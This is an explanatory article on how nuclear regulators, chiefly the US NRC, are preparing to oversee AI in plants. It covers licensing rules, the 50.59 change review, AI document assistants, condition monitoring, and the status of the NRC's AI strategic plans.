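# How nuclear regulators are preparing to oversee artificial intelligence in plant operations

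## What does a nuclear regulator control, and what counts as AI?

A nuclear regulator is a government agency that decides who may build and run a nuclear power plant, sets the conditions for doing so, and inspects the plant. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in the United Kingdom the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and in Canada the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC). None of them runs the plants it oversees. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, now mostly through machine learning. Nuclear plants have begun to use it, and regulators have to settle which uses need their approval, what evidence to ask for, and how far AI may act without a person.

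### The licence and who answers for safety

An operating licence is the NRC's permission to run a particular plant. Most of the rules for it are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50), *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. The NRC issues a licence once it finds that the application meets the law and the regulations, and it attaches any conditions it thinks necessary. The term cannot exceed 40 years, though the NRC may renew it. The holder must also obey rules that the NRC adopts after issuing the licence, so a future rule on AI could apply to plants that began operating decades ago.

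The licensee, the company that holds a plant's licence, remains responsible for the plant's safety even when it buys a monitoring program from a vendor. Part 50 lets the NRC act directly against a supplier for deliberate misconduct, such as knowingly providing false information, but the licensee must still find and fix honest errors in software it buys. The NRC kept to this principle in October 2026, when it finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use test data from government demonstration reactors. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement and must identify any difference between the demonstration reactor and their own project that could affect safety.

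### Which requirements bind

Not all American nuclear requirements have legal force. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in May 2023, lists the binding kinds in its front matter: laws, NRC regulations, licences with their technical specifications, and orders.

| Layer | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Yes | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 |
| NRC regulation | Yes | 10 CFR 50.54, on who may handle reactor controls |
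| Licence, with technical specifications | Yes, at that plant | A maximum pressure for the reactor coolant |
| Order | Yes, for those who receive it | An NRC instruction to one or more licensees |
| Regulatory guide | No, unless a regulation incorporates it | Regulatory Guide 1.147, on inspection methods |
| NUREG report | No | The strategic plan itself, NUREG-2261 |

Technical specifications turn general rules into numbers for a particular plant. The eCFR's *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) sorts them into several kinds. Safety limits protect the physical barriers that hold radioactivity in. If the plant exceeds one, the licensee must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. In an NRC example, the safety analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch in the reactor coolant system, so that figure becomes the limit, and the approved specification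 is attached to the operating licence. Safety system settings are the points at which automatic devices act, and the licensee must choose them so that the devices correct a problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. Other specifications set the minimum equipment that must be working, and the tests and calibrations that keep it working.

A licensee cannot change these specifications without the NRC's approval. For many other changes to the plant, the licensee itself decides whether it needs approval first, using a test called the 50.59 review.

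A regulatory guide describes one method that the NRC's staff will accept. A licensee may use another but must persuade the staff that it works, so the guides carry more weight in practice than their legal status suggests. Several guides on mechanical codes also have legal force because Part 50 incorporates them, and a licensee that uses the methods they list must meet the attached conditions. NUREG reports have less authority than regulatory guides. The NRC's five notional autonomy levels for AI appear in a NUREG report, so they do not bind licensees.

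### Safety-related equipment and defence in depth

How strictly the NRC regulates a piece of equipment depends on what the plant needs it for. Under Part 50, equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it during and after a design basis event to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and hold it in a safe state, or to prevent or limit a release that could expose people off the site. A design basis event is an accident or disturbance that the plant's designers had to plan for. Emergency cooling pumps and the circuits that trigger a shutdown are safety-related, but software that ranks maintenance orders normally is not.

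Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) expect this classification to determine most of the requirements an AI system must meet. In *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, they add that even a system with no safety function needs an evaluation to show that its failure would not compromise a safety function elsewhere.

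The classification is based on defence in depth. The NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* defines this as several independent and redundant layers of protection, so that the plant never relies exclusively on any one layer, however robust. A historical account by the agency, also titled *Defense in depth*, traces the idea to the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Their builders combined trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. They also included a second backup shutdown system, which would have wrecked the reactor to save its operators.

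The NRC also describes these layers of protection as a way to compensate for uncertainty, including a lack of operating experience with new technologies. AI is one such technology. A regulator can tolerate an imperfectly understood tool in one place if other layers back it up, but the layers have to be independent. If a licensee used one model to run a system and another, trained on the same data, to monitor it, a single flaw in the data could cause both to fail.

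### What licensed operators do

The crew in a control room watches the instruments, follows written procedures, responds to alarms and moves the controls. Part 50 defines "controls" narrowly as apparatus that, when manipulated, directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. With a few exceptions, such as trainees, only operators individually licensed by the NRC may use the controls. Senior operators hold a higher licence and direct the others. Staff may operate other equipment that could affect power only with the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls, and a licensed operator must be there whenever the reactor is running. A site with a single running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift.

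The operator's licence also covers only one facility and the controls listed in it, according to the eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*. 10 CFR 55.45, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires candidates to demonstrate that they can work within the control room team while following the plant's procedures. They must also know the emergency plan, including any responsibility they have for deciding whether to carry it out.

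Software that only gives advice doesn't formally change this arrangement, but a crew that has come to trust a program may stop checking it. The arrangement is also changing. In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a separate set of rules for new plants. Under its section on *Operator license requirements*, a person still needs authority from an NRC licence to act as an operator. But Part 53's section on *Facility licensee requirements*, published in the eCFR, treats load following (raising and lowering power to suit the grid) differently from Part 50. It allows load following if an operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system can immediately refuse a demand that would challenge safe operation, so the refusal need not come from a person. The NRC has since proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff as part of a wider overhaul that would also cover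 existing plants, as gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

### Machine learning, with one example

The NRC defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can go beyond defined results and scenarios and that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. Machine learning is the kind that matters most for plants. In conventional software a programmer writes the instructions, whereas in machine learning the programmer writes a procedure for fitting a model to data, and the data determine how the program behaves.

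Take the instruments on a coolant loop: several thermometers, a pressure gauge and a flow meter. In normal running their readings move together, because the physics of the loop ties them to one another. An engineer gathers some months of readings from a period when everything was in order, and fits a model that estimates each reading from all the others. In service, the program computes for each sensor *i* the difference

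r_i = x_i − x̂_i

where x_i is the actual reading and x̂_i is the model's estimate. For a sound sensor this difference hovers around zero. If one thermometer creeps upwards while its neighbours stay put, its difference grows, and once it passes a threshold the program flags that thermometer for a technician. With the threshold too low, the technician chases false alarms. With it too high, the warning comes late. At no point did anybody write down how warm that pipe ought to be at a given flow.

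The method depends on accurate readings. If the thermometer was already drifting during the months when the engineer collected them, the fitted model will treat the drift as normal. Muhlheim and colleagues mention that sensor drift may need correcting before anyone uses the data. They describe the records of existing plants as scattered, incomplete and full of errors, because utilities built their data systems long before they thought of AI. New reactor designs have no operating history, so developers usually have to generate training data by simulation.

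The Oak Ridge team also count older "expert systems" as AI, though these do not learn. People encode their knowledge in them as explicit rules. These systems can show the steps by which they reach a conclusion, and they are much easier to regulate than a model fitted to data.

### Automation is not autonomy

A footnote in the NRC's strategic plan distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system performs a specific task by following rules that people set in advance. An autonomous system uses an algorithm trained on data about the system, and that training determines both when it acts and what it does.

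The agency's example of automation is the reactor protection system, which trips the reactor (shuts it down rapidly) when a measured quantity goes beyond a fixed limit. The NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings* describes one plant's version, in which four instrument channels monitor selected conditions and trip the reactor if any of these leaves its preselected range. Engineers chose each limit in advance, based on the safety analysis. An inspector can read the limit in the technical specifications, feed a test signal into the channel and check that it responds at the right value, but an autonomous protection system need not have a fixed limit to check.

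Reactors have had automation of this kind for decades because some accidents happen too fast for people to respond. After a large loss of coolant, for example, emergency cooling has to start at once to prevent damage to the core. Muhlheim and colleagues note that a safety case typically cannot rely on a manual action needed within the first 30 minutes of an event. The automatic system therefore acts first, while the crew monitors it and serves as backup.

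The Oak Ridge report uses "autonomous" in two senses, however. Its table ranks five levels of automation by how much the human does, with a plant example for each. At the lowest level, operators run the demineralised water system by hand. At the middle level, they approve the machine's steps during the startup of an advanced boiling water reactor. The reactor trip is at the highest level, "autonomous operation". But the trip is also the NRC's standard example of automation *without* autonomy, and on the next page the report repeats the NRC's footnote about this. The table considers only how much people do, so by its measure reactors have been autonomous for a long time. The footnote is about where the rule came from, which is why it doesn't count a trip at a fixed limit as autonomous.

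The second measure is more useful for AI because it identifies what is new, but it doesn't cover every system. Suppose a trained model detected the start of a leak, and a fixed rule then closed a particular valve. Training would determine when the system acted but not what it did, and the footnote requires both. The system would be neither plain automation nor autonomy in the NRC's sense, though its reliability would depend on the trained model.

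### Why AI is awkward for this kind of regulator

Nuclear regulation fixes limits in advance, along with the equipment that enforces them and the tests that check the equipment. A trained model is hard to fix in this way, partly because its behavior depends on its training data. To predict what the model will do, a reviewer has to know which conditions the data covered and whether the plant still resembles them. New fuel or a replaced pump can change how sensor readings relate to one another, even if the software stays the same. The NRC lists this problem, called data drift, among the technical considerations for its decisions on AI, along with explainability and model maintenance.

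Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but a model fitted to this year's readings may behave differently from last year's in cases that nobody thought to compare. The licensee can freeze the model and let it become outdated, or update it and reassess it each time. A model that kept learning in service would be even harder to assess, because the version in use would no longer be quite the one the licensee had tested.

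Large neural networks are also harder to inspect than conventional software. Reviewers of conventional software can in principle trace each output to the instructions that produced it. A large neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numerical weights, and reading those one by one explains very little. Muhlheim and colleagues conclude that such a system might fail in ways its engineers did not anticipate, and that it may be difficult to establish afterwards who was responsible.

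Nobody can inspect an operator's mind line by line either, so the NRC examines operators, ties each licence to one plant, requires regular requalification and has a senior operator supervise them. But an examination works because people who pass it tend to be competent at similar tasks as well, whereas a model can do very well on its test cases and badly on an input slightly outside them.

The Oak Ridge team described the consequences for verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does its job in use). Engineers can do both, at least in part, for some AI systems. For others, they can validate the whole system but can't verify any of its components, and for some they can do neither. Where verification fails, engineers have to rely on testing, and they need a very large number of tests to show by testing alone that failures are as rare as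 a reactor's safety functions require.

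## Where do nuclear plants use AI today, and when must a regulator approve it?

Most of the AI in American nuclear plants today is used to find and draft documents. Plants must document that they comply with the rules, and they record their response to every problem, from cracked pavement to a reactor fault. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI during the year and that most had accepted. These figures cover AI products in general, so they don't show how many reactors use NIVA, an assistant open to the whole fleet, or how much a plant uses the products it has accepted.

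### Assistants that search documents

NIVA, short for Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, went on general release in August 2026. Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which plant owners hold one another to safety standards; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association. The three bodies chose Atomic Canyon through a competition, according to *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (Axios, 2026). *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists INPO as sponsor and EPRI as project manager, with an oversight committee drawn from the three bodies and five power companies. Austin presented these slides at an NRC symposium, but the NRC has no seat on the committee.

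World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants that plants tried for six months before the launch. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was among the early users. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions using NRC regulatory guides and NUREG reports, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches the industry's records of past events and problems.

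Both search by meaning as well as by keyword. Atomic Canyon trained a family of models on 53 million pages of NRC documents to turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. The software converts a question in the same way and finds the nearest passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the answers include citations that staff can check against the original record. The magazine also says Atomic Canyon's earlier work at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved that the software could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but it gives no error rate.

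Diablo Canyon uses a related product, Neutron, which can search a station's own licence documents, procedures and maintenance history. Another start-up, Nuclearn, also sells document tools. IEEE Spectrum reports that Nuclearn has more than 65 US partners, including a developer of small reactors. In the company's slides, *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, Fox instead says the product is used at more than 65 reactors worldwide.

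None of these assistants can operate equipment. IEEE Spectrum reported that the NIVA and Nuclearn models so far "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". The next NIVA assistant will come closer by giving advice about particular machines, though a person would still do the work. Austin's slides describe it as producing "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". Nuclear Engineering International expects it to suggest where equipment may have failed and to guide staff through a diagnosis step by step. The slides scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026, but by August the company was promising only a pilot later in the year.

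### Equipment, problem reports and control

Condition monitoring already gives advice of that sort by warning staff that a machine is likely to fail. *Nuclear's comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI*, an article by the consultancy Verdantix, describes a pilot at Comanche Peak in Texas, where the plant's owner, Luminant, tried wireless monitoring and predictive analytics from the supplier Azima DLI without replacing existing systems. AI also helps teams review inspection data during maintenance outages, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026). In research at Argonne National Laboratory, engineers joined a diagnostic program called PRO-AID to a language model that explains faults to operators in plain words, as Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes.

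The use of AI on problem reports is harder to classify. When staff report a problem, someone has to decide how serious it is, whether it counts as an equipment failure under the NRC's maintenance rule, and whether the plant must notify the agency. Fox's slides describe how Nuclearn is considering using AI for the last two decisions, including filling in the forms. The AI would produce only paperwork, but that paperwork would affect which failures the NRC hears about.

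Work on reactor control is still at universities and national laboratories. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Purdue University engineers had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first in the United States. Automatic control does not require a trained model, so the test alone does not show that AI controlled the reactor. Two other projects do involve AI. Microsoft and the Department of Energy are working to automate reactor control at national laboratories, according to *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026). Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA are preparing PROMETHEUS, which POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) describes as a demonstration of an autonomous, AI-driven reactor.

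| Use | What it touches | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching rules, procedures and past events | Paperwork | In everyday use |
| Drafting regulatory reviews and sorting problem reports | Paperwork that affects what the NRC sees | On offer from at least one vendor |
| Monitoring equipment condition | Advice on equipment, mostly not safety-related | Pilots and some routine use |
| Suggesting causes of faults | Advice on equipment, possibly safety-related | Pilot planned |
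| Adjusting reactor power | Plant control | Research and demonstration projects |

Nuclear plants still use AI mainly for applications that are not safety-related, much as Muhlheim and colleagues found in 2023.

### The 50.59 review, step by step

The NRC approves only certain changes to a plant, not software as such. In a review under 10 CFR 50.59, the licensee's staff compare a proposed change with the licensee's final safety analysis report, which the licensee must keep up to date. The report describes the plant and how it works, and includes the analyses showing that it can withstand accidents.

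Engineers follow an industry guide, NEI 96-07, which splits the work into stages. First they determine whether 50.59 applies. If another regulation sets more specific criteria for the change, they use those instead. They must also check the technical specifications, because under eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, a change that requires new technical specifications always needs a licence amendment.

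The licensee then screens the proposal. The regulation defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will be accomplished. A design function is roughly a job that the safety analysis report relies on a piece of equipment to do. If the proposal affects none of these, and is not a test or experiment outside what the report describes, it "screens out" and the licensee may go ahead.

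A proposal that remains goes to a full evaluation against eight criteria. The licensee needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. raise the frequency of an accident already in the report by more than a minimal amount;
2. raise the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety by more than a minimal amount;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
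4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. make possible an accident of a type the report has not evaluated;
6. make possible a malfunction, in equipment important to safety, with a result the report has not evaluated;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analyses or to establish the plant's design bases.

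If any answer is "yes", the licensee must obtain a licence amendment from the NRC before making the change. A "yes" means that the NRC must decide, not that the change is unsafe. If all eight answers are "no", the licensee can make the change without the NRC's prior approval but must record its reasons. It must keep the records of changes to the facility until the licence ends and, at least every 24 months, send the NRC a brief description of the changes and a summary of the evaluation of each. The NRC checks these changes afterwards, through reports and inspections.

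Few proposals get as far as the eight criteria. Fox estimates in a set of slides that a plant carries out about ten screenings and a hundred determinations of whether the rule applies for each full evaluation. The outcome therefore nearly always depends on the early stages, where a wrong answer can end the review before anyone considers the criteria.

### Two uses of AI under the same test

Suppose a plant installs an assistant that retrieves procedures. When a technician asks how to test a valve, it displays the relevant page of the approved procedure. Installing the assistant doesn't change the technical specifications, what the valve does, how it does it, or the wording of the procedure, and no safety analysis covers how staff look up documents. The assistant therefore screens out, and the plant doesn't need to evaluate it against the eight criteria.

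That result depends on how people use the program. In 50.59, "procedures" includes the operator actions and response times that the safety analysis assumes. If a control room crew relied on the assistant for its emergency steps, and the analysis assumed that the crew would act within a certain number of minutes, a slow or wrong answer could affect that assumption. The same software might then need a full evaluation. A version that wrote its own summary of a procedure for technicians to follow in place of the approved text might also need one.

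Suppose the licensee wants to use the sensor model from the previous section to decide how often to calibrate a safety-related pressure transmitter that helps trip the reactor. The model estimates each sensor's reading from the others and flags any sensor whose reading strays from the estimate. Technicians now calibrate the transmitter every 24 months. Under the new scheme, they would wait 48 months unless the model flagged it.

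If the technical specifications set the 24-month interval, the licensee needs a license amendment to change it, however good the model is, because the specifications themselves have to change.

If they do not fix the interval, the engineers go on to screening, and the proposal does not screen out because the evaluation showing that the trip works would now depend on the model. In a hypothetical example, the transmitter can drift by up to 0.5 pounds per square inch (psi) a month, and the engineers who chose the trip setting allowed for 12 psi of drift. Calibrating every 24 months keeps the drift within that allowance (0.5 × 24 = 12). Over 48 months the drift could reach 24 psi, and the trip might come too late unless the model had detected the drift first.

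At least three of the eight criteria become difficult to answer with a "no". The second concerns the likelihood of a malfunction, so the licensee would need evidence of how often the model misses a drifting transmitter. The sixth covers malfunctions with new results. A reactor has several transmitters measuring the same pressure, and if they all drift in the same direction, the model's estimate may drift with them and the difference between the estimate and the readings may stay near zero. If the safety analysis had considered only one faulty channel at a time, several wrong channels would be a new result. The eighth applies if the safety analysis report describes how engineers calculate drift and the licensee replaces that method with a trained model that the NRC has not approved for the purpose. The licensee would have to apply for approval unless it could answer "no" to all of these.

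A small change to the scheme would probably avoid all this. If the plant kept its 24-month calibrations and used the model only to order extra ones, the safety analysis would not depend on the model, and a missed warning would leave the plant no worse protected than before. The important distinction is therefore whether a tool's advice adds checks or removes them, regardless of whether its supplier calls it advisory.

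The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would loosen parts of the test. It came out on 1 July 2026 as a package of 17 measures, according to POWER Magazine. For the first two criteria, a licensee could show that an increase was minimal by calculating the change in the expected frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity, if the plant also kept its safety margins and defence in depth. The plant's risk model would have to cover the proposed change fully. That would be hard for the calibration scheme, because someone would first have to quantify how often the AI fails.

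For the eighth criterion, the licensee could adopt a new method of analysis without an amendment if the NRC had approved its programme for checking such methods. The NRC would then judge how a company tests its models instead of judging each model. The NRC argues that computing has advanced so far that the present rule discourages licensees from adopting better tools. Licensees could use this route for trained models in safety analysis, though each method would need a checking process that the NRC had approved for it. The proposal was not yet in force in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same presidential order.

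### What reaches the NRC

Because a document assistant screens out under 50.59, most AI so far has entered plants without an application to the NRC. The regulation is meant to allow this, but it leaves the NRC with no finding on whether these tools are accurate. If a tool is not a "change" as the regulation defines it, the licensee also does not have to write an evaluation of it under 50.59 or list it in the 24-month report. The NRC can learn about such tools from inspectors, conferences and the press, but a count of applications would greatly understate how much AI the plants use.

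A supplier that wants approval for a more ambitious use can submit a topical report instead of going through a single plant's amendment. The report describes a method once, and many licensees can cite it after the NRC accepts it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used topical reports and other submissions to the agency in a study of AI, automation and "digital twins" (computer models kept in step with real equipment). The NRC has reviewed sensor monitoring methods, but little is documented about newer machine learning. The NRC's project plan for AI referred to applications involving the technology that "may be submitted". The 2026 accounts of NIVA and Nuclearn mention no amendment or topical report for either product, and they identify no approved application for a machine learning system in a safety-related role, though trade coverage could easily miss one.

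AI can draft parts of a licence application, whether or not the reactor itself uses AI. In April 2026 the American Nuclear Society reported that the Department of Energy had completed a demonstration in which a tool from the company Everstar generated a chapter of an NRC licence application.

Nuclearn wants to automate the 50.59 review itself. According to Fox's slides, the company gave the job to Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, and it produced four screening questions instead of the two in NEI 96-07. The four questions followed the regulation's categories of equipment, procedures, methods and tests, but they were not the industry's procedure. Much stronger models have appeared since. Nuclearn's solution was to split the work into small tasks, with separate AI agents to research the licence, assess the change and challenge the result. Deciding whether the rule applies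 to a change takes more than 80 calls to a language model.

Fox considers the first two stages "deployable today" and the full evaluation possible but difficult. The slides give only a "maybe" for the technical rigour of the finished reports. Evaluations are also the hardest stage for engineers, but the first two stages, which Fox is readiest to automate, screen out about 99 of every 100 proposals. If an AI system wrongly screened out a change, neither the NRC nor the engineers who might have spotted the problem would see it. The slides propose review by colleagues and managers as a model for checking the AI's work, and the licensee would still be responsible for the result.

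### Advice that shapes a safety decision

Gizmodo's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence Is Being Used at a Nuclear* reported that Diablo Canyon's document assistant only helped workers navigate technical reports and regulations, but that some lawmakers and AI experts wanted more guardrails because they worried it opened the way to further uses. An AI program's advice can influence a safety decision even if no one has reviewed the program. A plant could add one modest function after another, each of which screened out of further review, and end up with staff who depend on AI for much of what they know about the plant's condition.

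The industry replies that people will keep making the decisions. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) relays the view that AI should give operators and experts information to help them decide, and that the industry will not let it take control of reactors. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, expects regulation and risk to keep people involved in running plants for a very long time, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the IEEE Spectrum article. The companies can also point to the citations, which let an engineer check an answer before acting on it.

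This is a good answer to the fear that AI will take over the controls, but much of the worry about its advice remains. Citations help an engineer check what the program found, but they are little help in spotting what it missed. A troubleshooting assistant may give accurate citations for three possible causes of a fault and still leave out the real one.

The 50.59 review gives some protection because it covers changes that staff make to the plant on an AI's advice. If an assistant recommends a different setting for a safety-related pump, engineers have to review the new setting even though nobody reviewed the assistant. But advice that leads to no change gets no such review. If a program rates a worn part as fit for another year, or a failure as too minor to report, and the engineer agrees, there is no change to evaluate.

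## What has the US regulator planned for AI, and how much has it done?

American plants adopt most AI without applying to the NRC, but since fiscal year 2021 the agency has been preparing for the uses that will require an application. It made an inventory of its own AI projects, asked the industry questions through the Federal Register, and held three public workshops. These persuaded it that plants could start deploying AI in the near term. The NRC published a draft strategic plan in July 2022 and the final version, NUREG-2261, in May 2023. The plan covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027, ending on 30 September 2027.

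NUREG-2261 sets out work for the NRC's staff and places no requirements on plants. In it, the NRC predicted that "within the next few years" a licensee or applicant might use AI in a way that needed NRC approval or oversight, and it wanted reviewers who could handle such a case. The NRC did not promise new rules, and any guidance or rulemaking, "if needed", would go through the usual procedures.

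### Five goals and a calendar

The NRC listed its goals in order of priority:

1. be ready to make regulatory decisions about AI, with whatever guidance, rules or inspection procedures that takes;
2. set up committees to coordinate the work;
3. build partnerships with industry, other agencies and foreign regulators;
4. hire and train people who understand AI;
5. use AI inside the agency, so that staff learn how to judge it.

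Readiness is the purpose of the whole plan, and the other four goals support it.

The NRC's *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* breaks the goals into tasks, most with a due date. Under the readiness goal, contractors were to write four reports. One would assess whether existing regulations and guides fit AI, and another would identify AI standards from other industries that the NRC could use. A third would propose a framework for evaluating the safety and security of AI, and the fourth would propose a technical basis for deciding how strict to be with each degree of autonomy. The staff would also ask vendors and licensees what AI applications they expected to submit, so that the agency could budget for reviewers.

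After the reports, the NRC would turn the findings into regulatory guides, inspection procedures or regulations. Its calendar lists the dates for those steps as "TBD", and the agency warned that the work might run past 2027. The NRC could therefore meet every deadline it has set without issuing any guidance that a plant could use.

The NRC gave reasons for its caution: few contractors knew both AI and nuclear regulation, experts did not agree on what a comprehensive AI standard would contain, and resolving the industry's comments on a proposed framework could take a lot of effort. The agency also made several tasks depend on what companies told it about their plans, because without that information it could not predict its workload, the skills it would need to hire, or which pilot projects to run.

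### What commenters asked for

Companies that commented on the draft mostly wanted to know what the NRC would expect of them. The agency answered in its *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix*.

Brian Golchert of the reactor supplier Westinghouse feared that future regulations would "what if us to death", requiring so many model checks and uncertainty studies that AI would no longer be worth the cost. The NRC accepted that its requirements could push companies towards simpler methods but did not change the plan in response. Golchert also asked whether a company that designs a part with AI, then tests the finished part in the traditional way, would have to submit the AI as well. The agency added a few words to make clear that the plan covered design as well as operation, but left his question for later.

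Bradley Fox of Nuclearn objected to the phrase "could impact", which the draft used to separate AI that matters to safety from AI that does not. Fox said that engineers and inspectors had argued over the word "could" for years, and that someone could make a case that even a search program affects plant safety. The NRC replied that it could not yet say which AI applications might need its approval.

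Marty Murphy of Curtiss-Wright Scientech, which sells software and services to plants, asked how the NRC would form a position on AI uses that need no approval, and where the inspection procedures were. The NRC answered that such detail did not belong in a strategic plan and that it would follow its existing processes, including those through which companies can contest a new agency position. Murphy's question has proved relevant, because nearly all the AI that plants have since adopted needs no approval.

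Edward Chen, a member of the public, had the most visible effect on the text of any commenter. Chen warned that models would lose accuracy as a reactor aged, and found none of the usual remedies satisfactory. Chen argued that even if engineers issue checked updates, the old and new versions may contradict each other, and operators will not know which to trust. Chen called a model that keeps learning in service "incredibly dangerous".

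The NRC disputed that freezing a model always makes the model irrelevant, and it declined to speculate about solutions. But it added the plan's list of technical considerations partly in response to Chen. In its answers, the NRC typically named a problem and put off saying what would count as solving it. That was defensible in 2022, since the agency had few concrete proposals to consider.

### A second plan with nearly the same name

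In September 2025 the NRC published another AI strategic plan, this one for its own use of AI. The idea goes back to October 2023, when the NRC's chair, Christopher Hanson, asked the staff how AI could improve the agency's work. Furstenau (2024), in *Advancing the Use of Artificial Intelligence at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, told the commissioners that 23 offices had proposed 61 uses. Current AI tools suited 36 of them, such as summarising meetings and sorting public comments on proposed rules, and the other 25 did not need AI. Furstenau recommended an agency-wide strategy with "an internal focus" to complement the 2023 plan.

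Flanders, the agency's chief AI officer at the time, wrote the *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*. According to a notice by the NRC (2025), the plan responds to an executive order on American leadership in AI and to a White House budget office memorandum on how federal agencies should use the technology. Its three goals are to make staff more productive, to train them to use AI, and to build the computing systems and data that this requires. The listed uses include helping to review applications to raise a plant's power output, prepare inspections and write first drafts.

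None of the three goals concerns AI that a plant might use, and the document contains none of the 2023 tasks on standards, evaluation or autonomy. Flanders did not mention NUREG-2261 either, whether to withdraw it or to continue it. Anyone who read the FY26 plan as a successor to the 2023 plan would conclude that the NRC had stopped preparing to regulate AI in plants.

The 2023 goals remain in force, since the NRC still cited the project plan in November 2026 on its web page about AI in the industry, alongside the gap assessment, international work and workshops. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) presented the work of an NRC group whose advice was to feed into future revisions of the plan.

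They have become less prominent, though. The agency's main page on the subject is now the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the term that a September 2026 executive order told agencies to use for AI. It lists three accomplishments: a steering committee, the September 2026 workshop, and the FY26 plan, which it calls "the NRC's AI Strategic Plan". A year earlier the same page, then the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also listed the gap assessment and the principles paper with Canada and the United Kingdom. In a section on the next 12 months, the agency promised to "further develop the regulatory framework" for AI in regulated activities. The 2026 page has no such section.

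### Results, goal by goal

The due dates below come from the original project plan and are converted from fiscal quarters. The NRC had revised the plan by September 2025, so some dates may have changed. "Not listed" means the result is not on the NRC's November 2026 page on AI in the industry.

| Task | Due by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap assessment of rules and guides | September 2024 | Published October 2024 |
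| Report on AI standards | June 2025 | Not listed |
| Framework for evaluating AI safety and security | September 2025 | Not listed; narrower work continues |
| Collecting companies' AI plans | September 2024 | Not listed |
| Report on autonomous operation | December 2026 | Not listed |
| New guidance or rules | No date | Not listed |
| Principles paper with Canada and the UK | December 2024 | Published September 2024 |
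| Workshops on AI characteristics and on regulatory gaps | September 2023 and September 2024 | Both held on time |
| AI skills models in use for staff | December 2025 | Not listed |
| Proof-of-concept tests | September 2027 | Related exercise with national laboratories |

The gap assessment for readiness, the NRC's most important goal, arrived almost on schedule, but progress then slowed. Eleven months later, the follow-up working group placed new rulemaking among its least preferred options and favoured guidance documents, chosen subject by subject. It also asked the industry whether companies would rather have NRC guidance or write their own. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

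The agency has gone furthest with condition monitoring. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, counted five NRC reports on it between October 2024 and February 2026. The latest explores a graded approach, in which four factors determine how closely the NRC should examine a monitoring scheme:

- how much the component matters to safety;
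- whether the program describes a condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts one;
- what would happen if the program were wrong;
- how well proven the technology is.

This idea is usable and would let the NRC set light requirements for a program that monitors a minor pump. But it is still research, and no licensee can yet rely on it as an accepted method. At a public meeting in May 2026, Iyengar described a framework for machine learning that was still in development and covered only the monitoring of "passive components", which are parts such as pipes that work without moving. The NRC's summary, *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), says that what the agency learned at the meeting would support future guidance "as needed".

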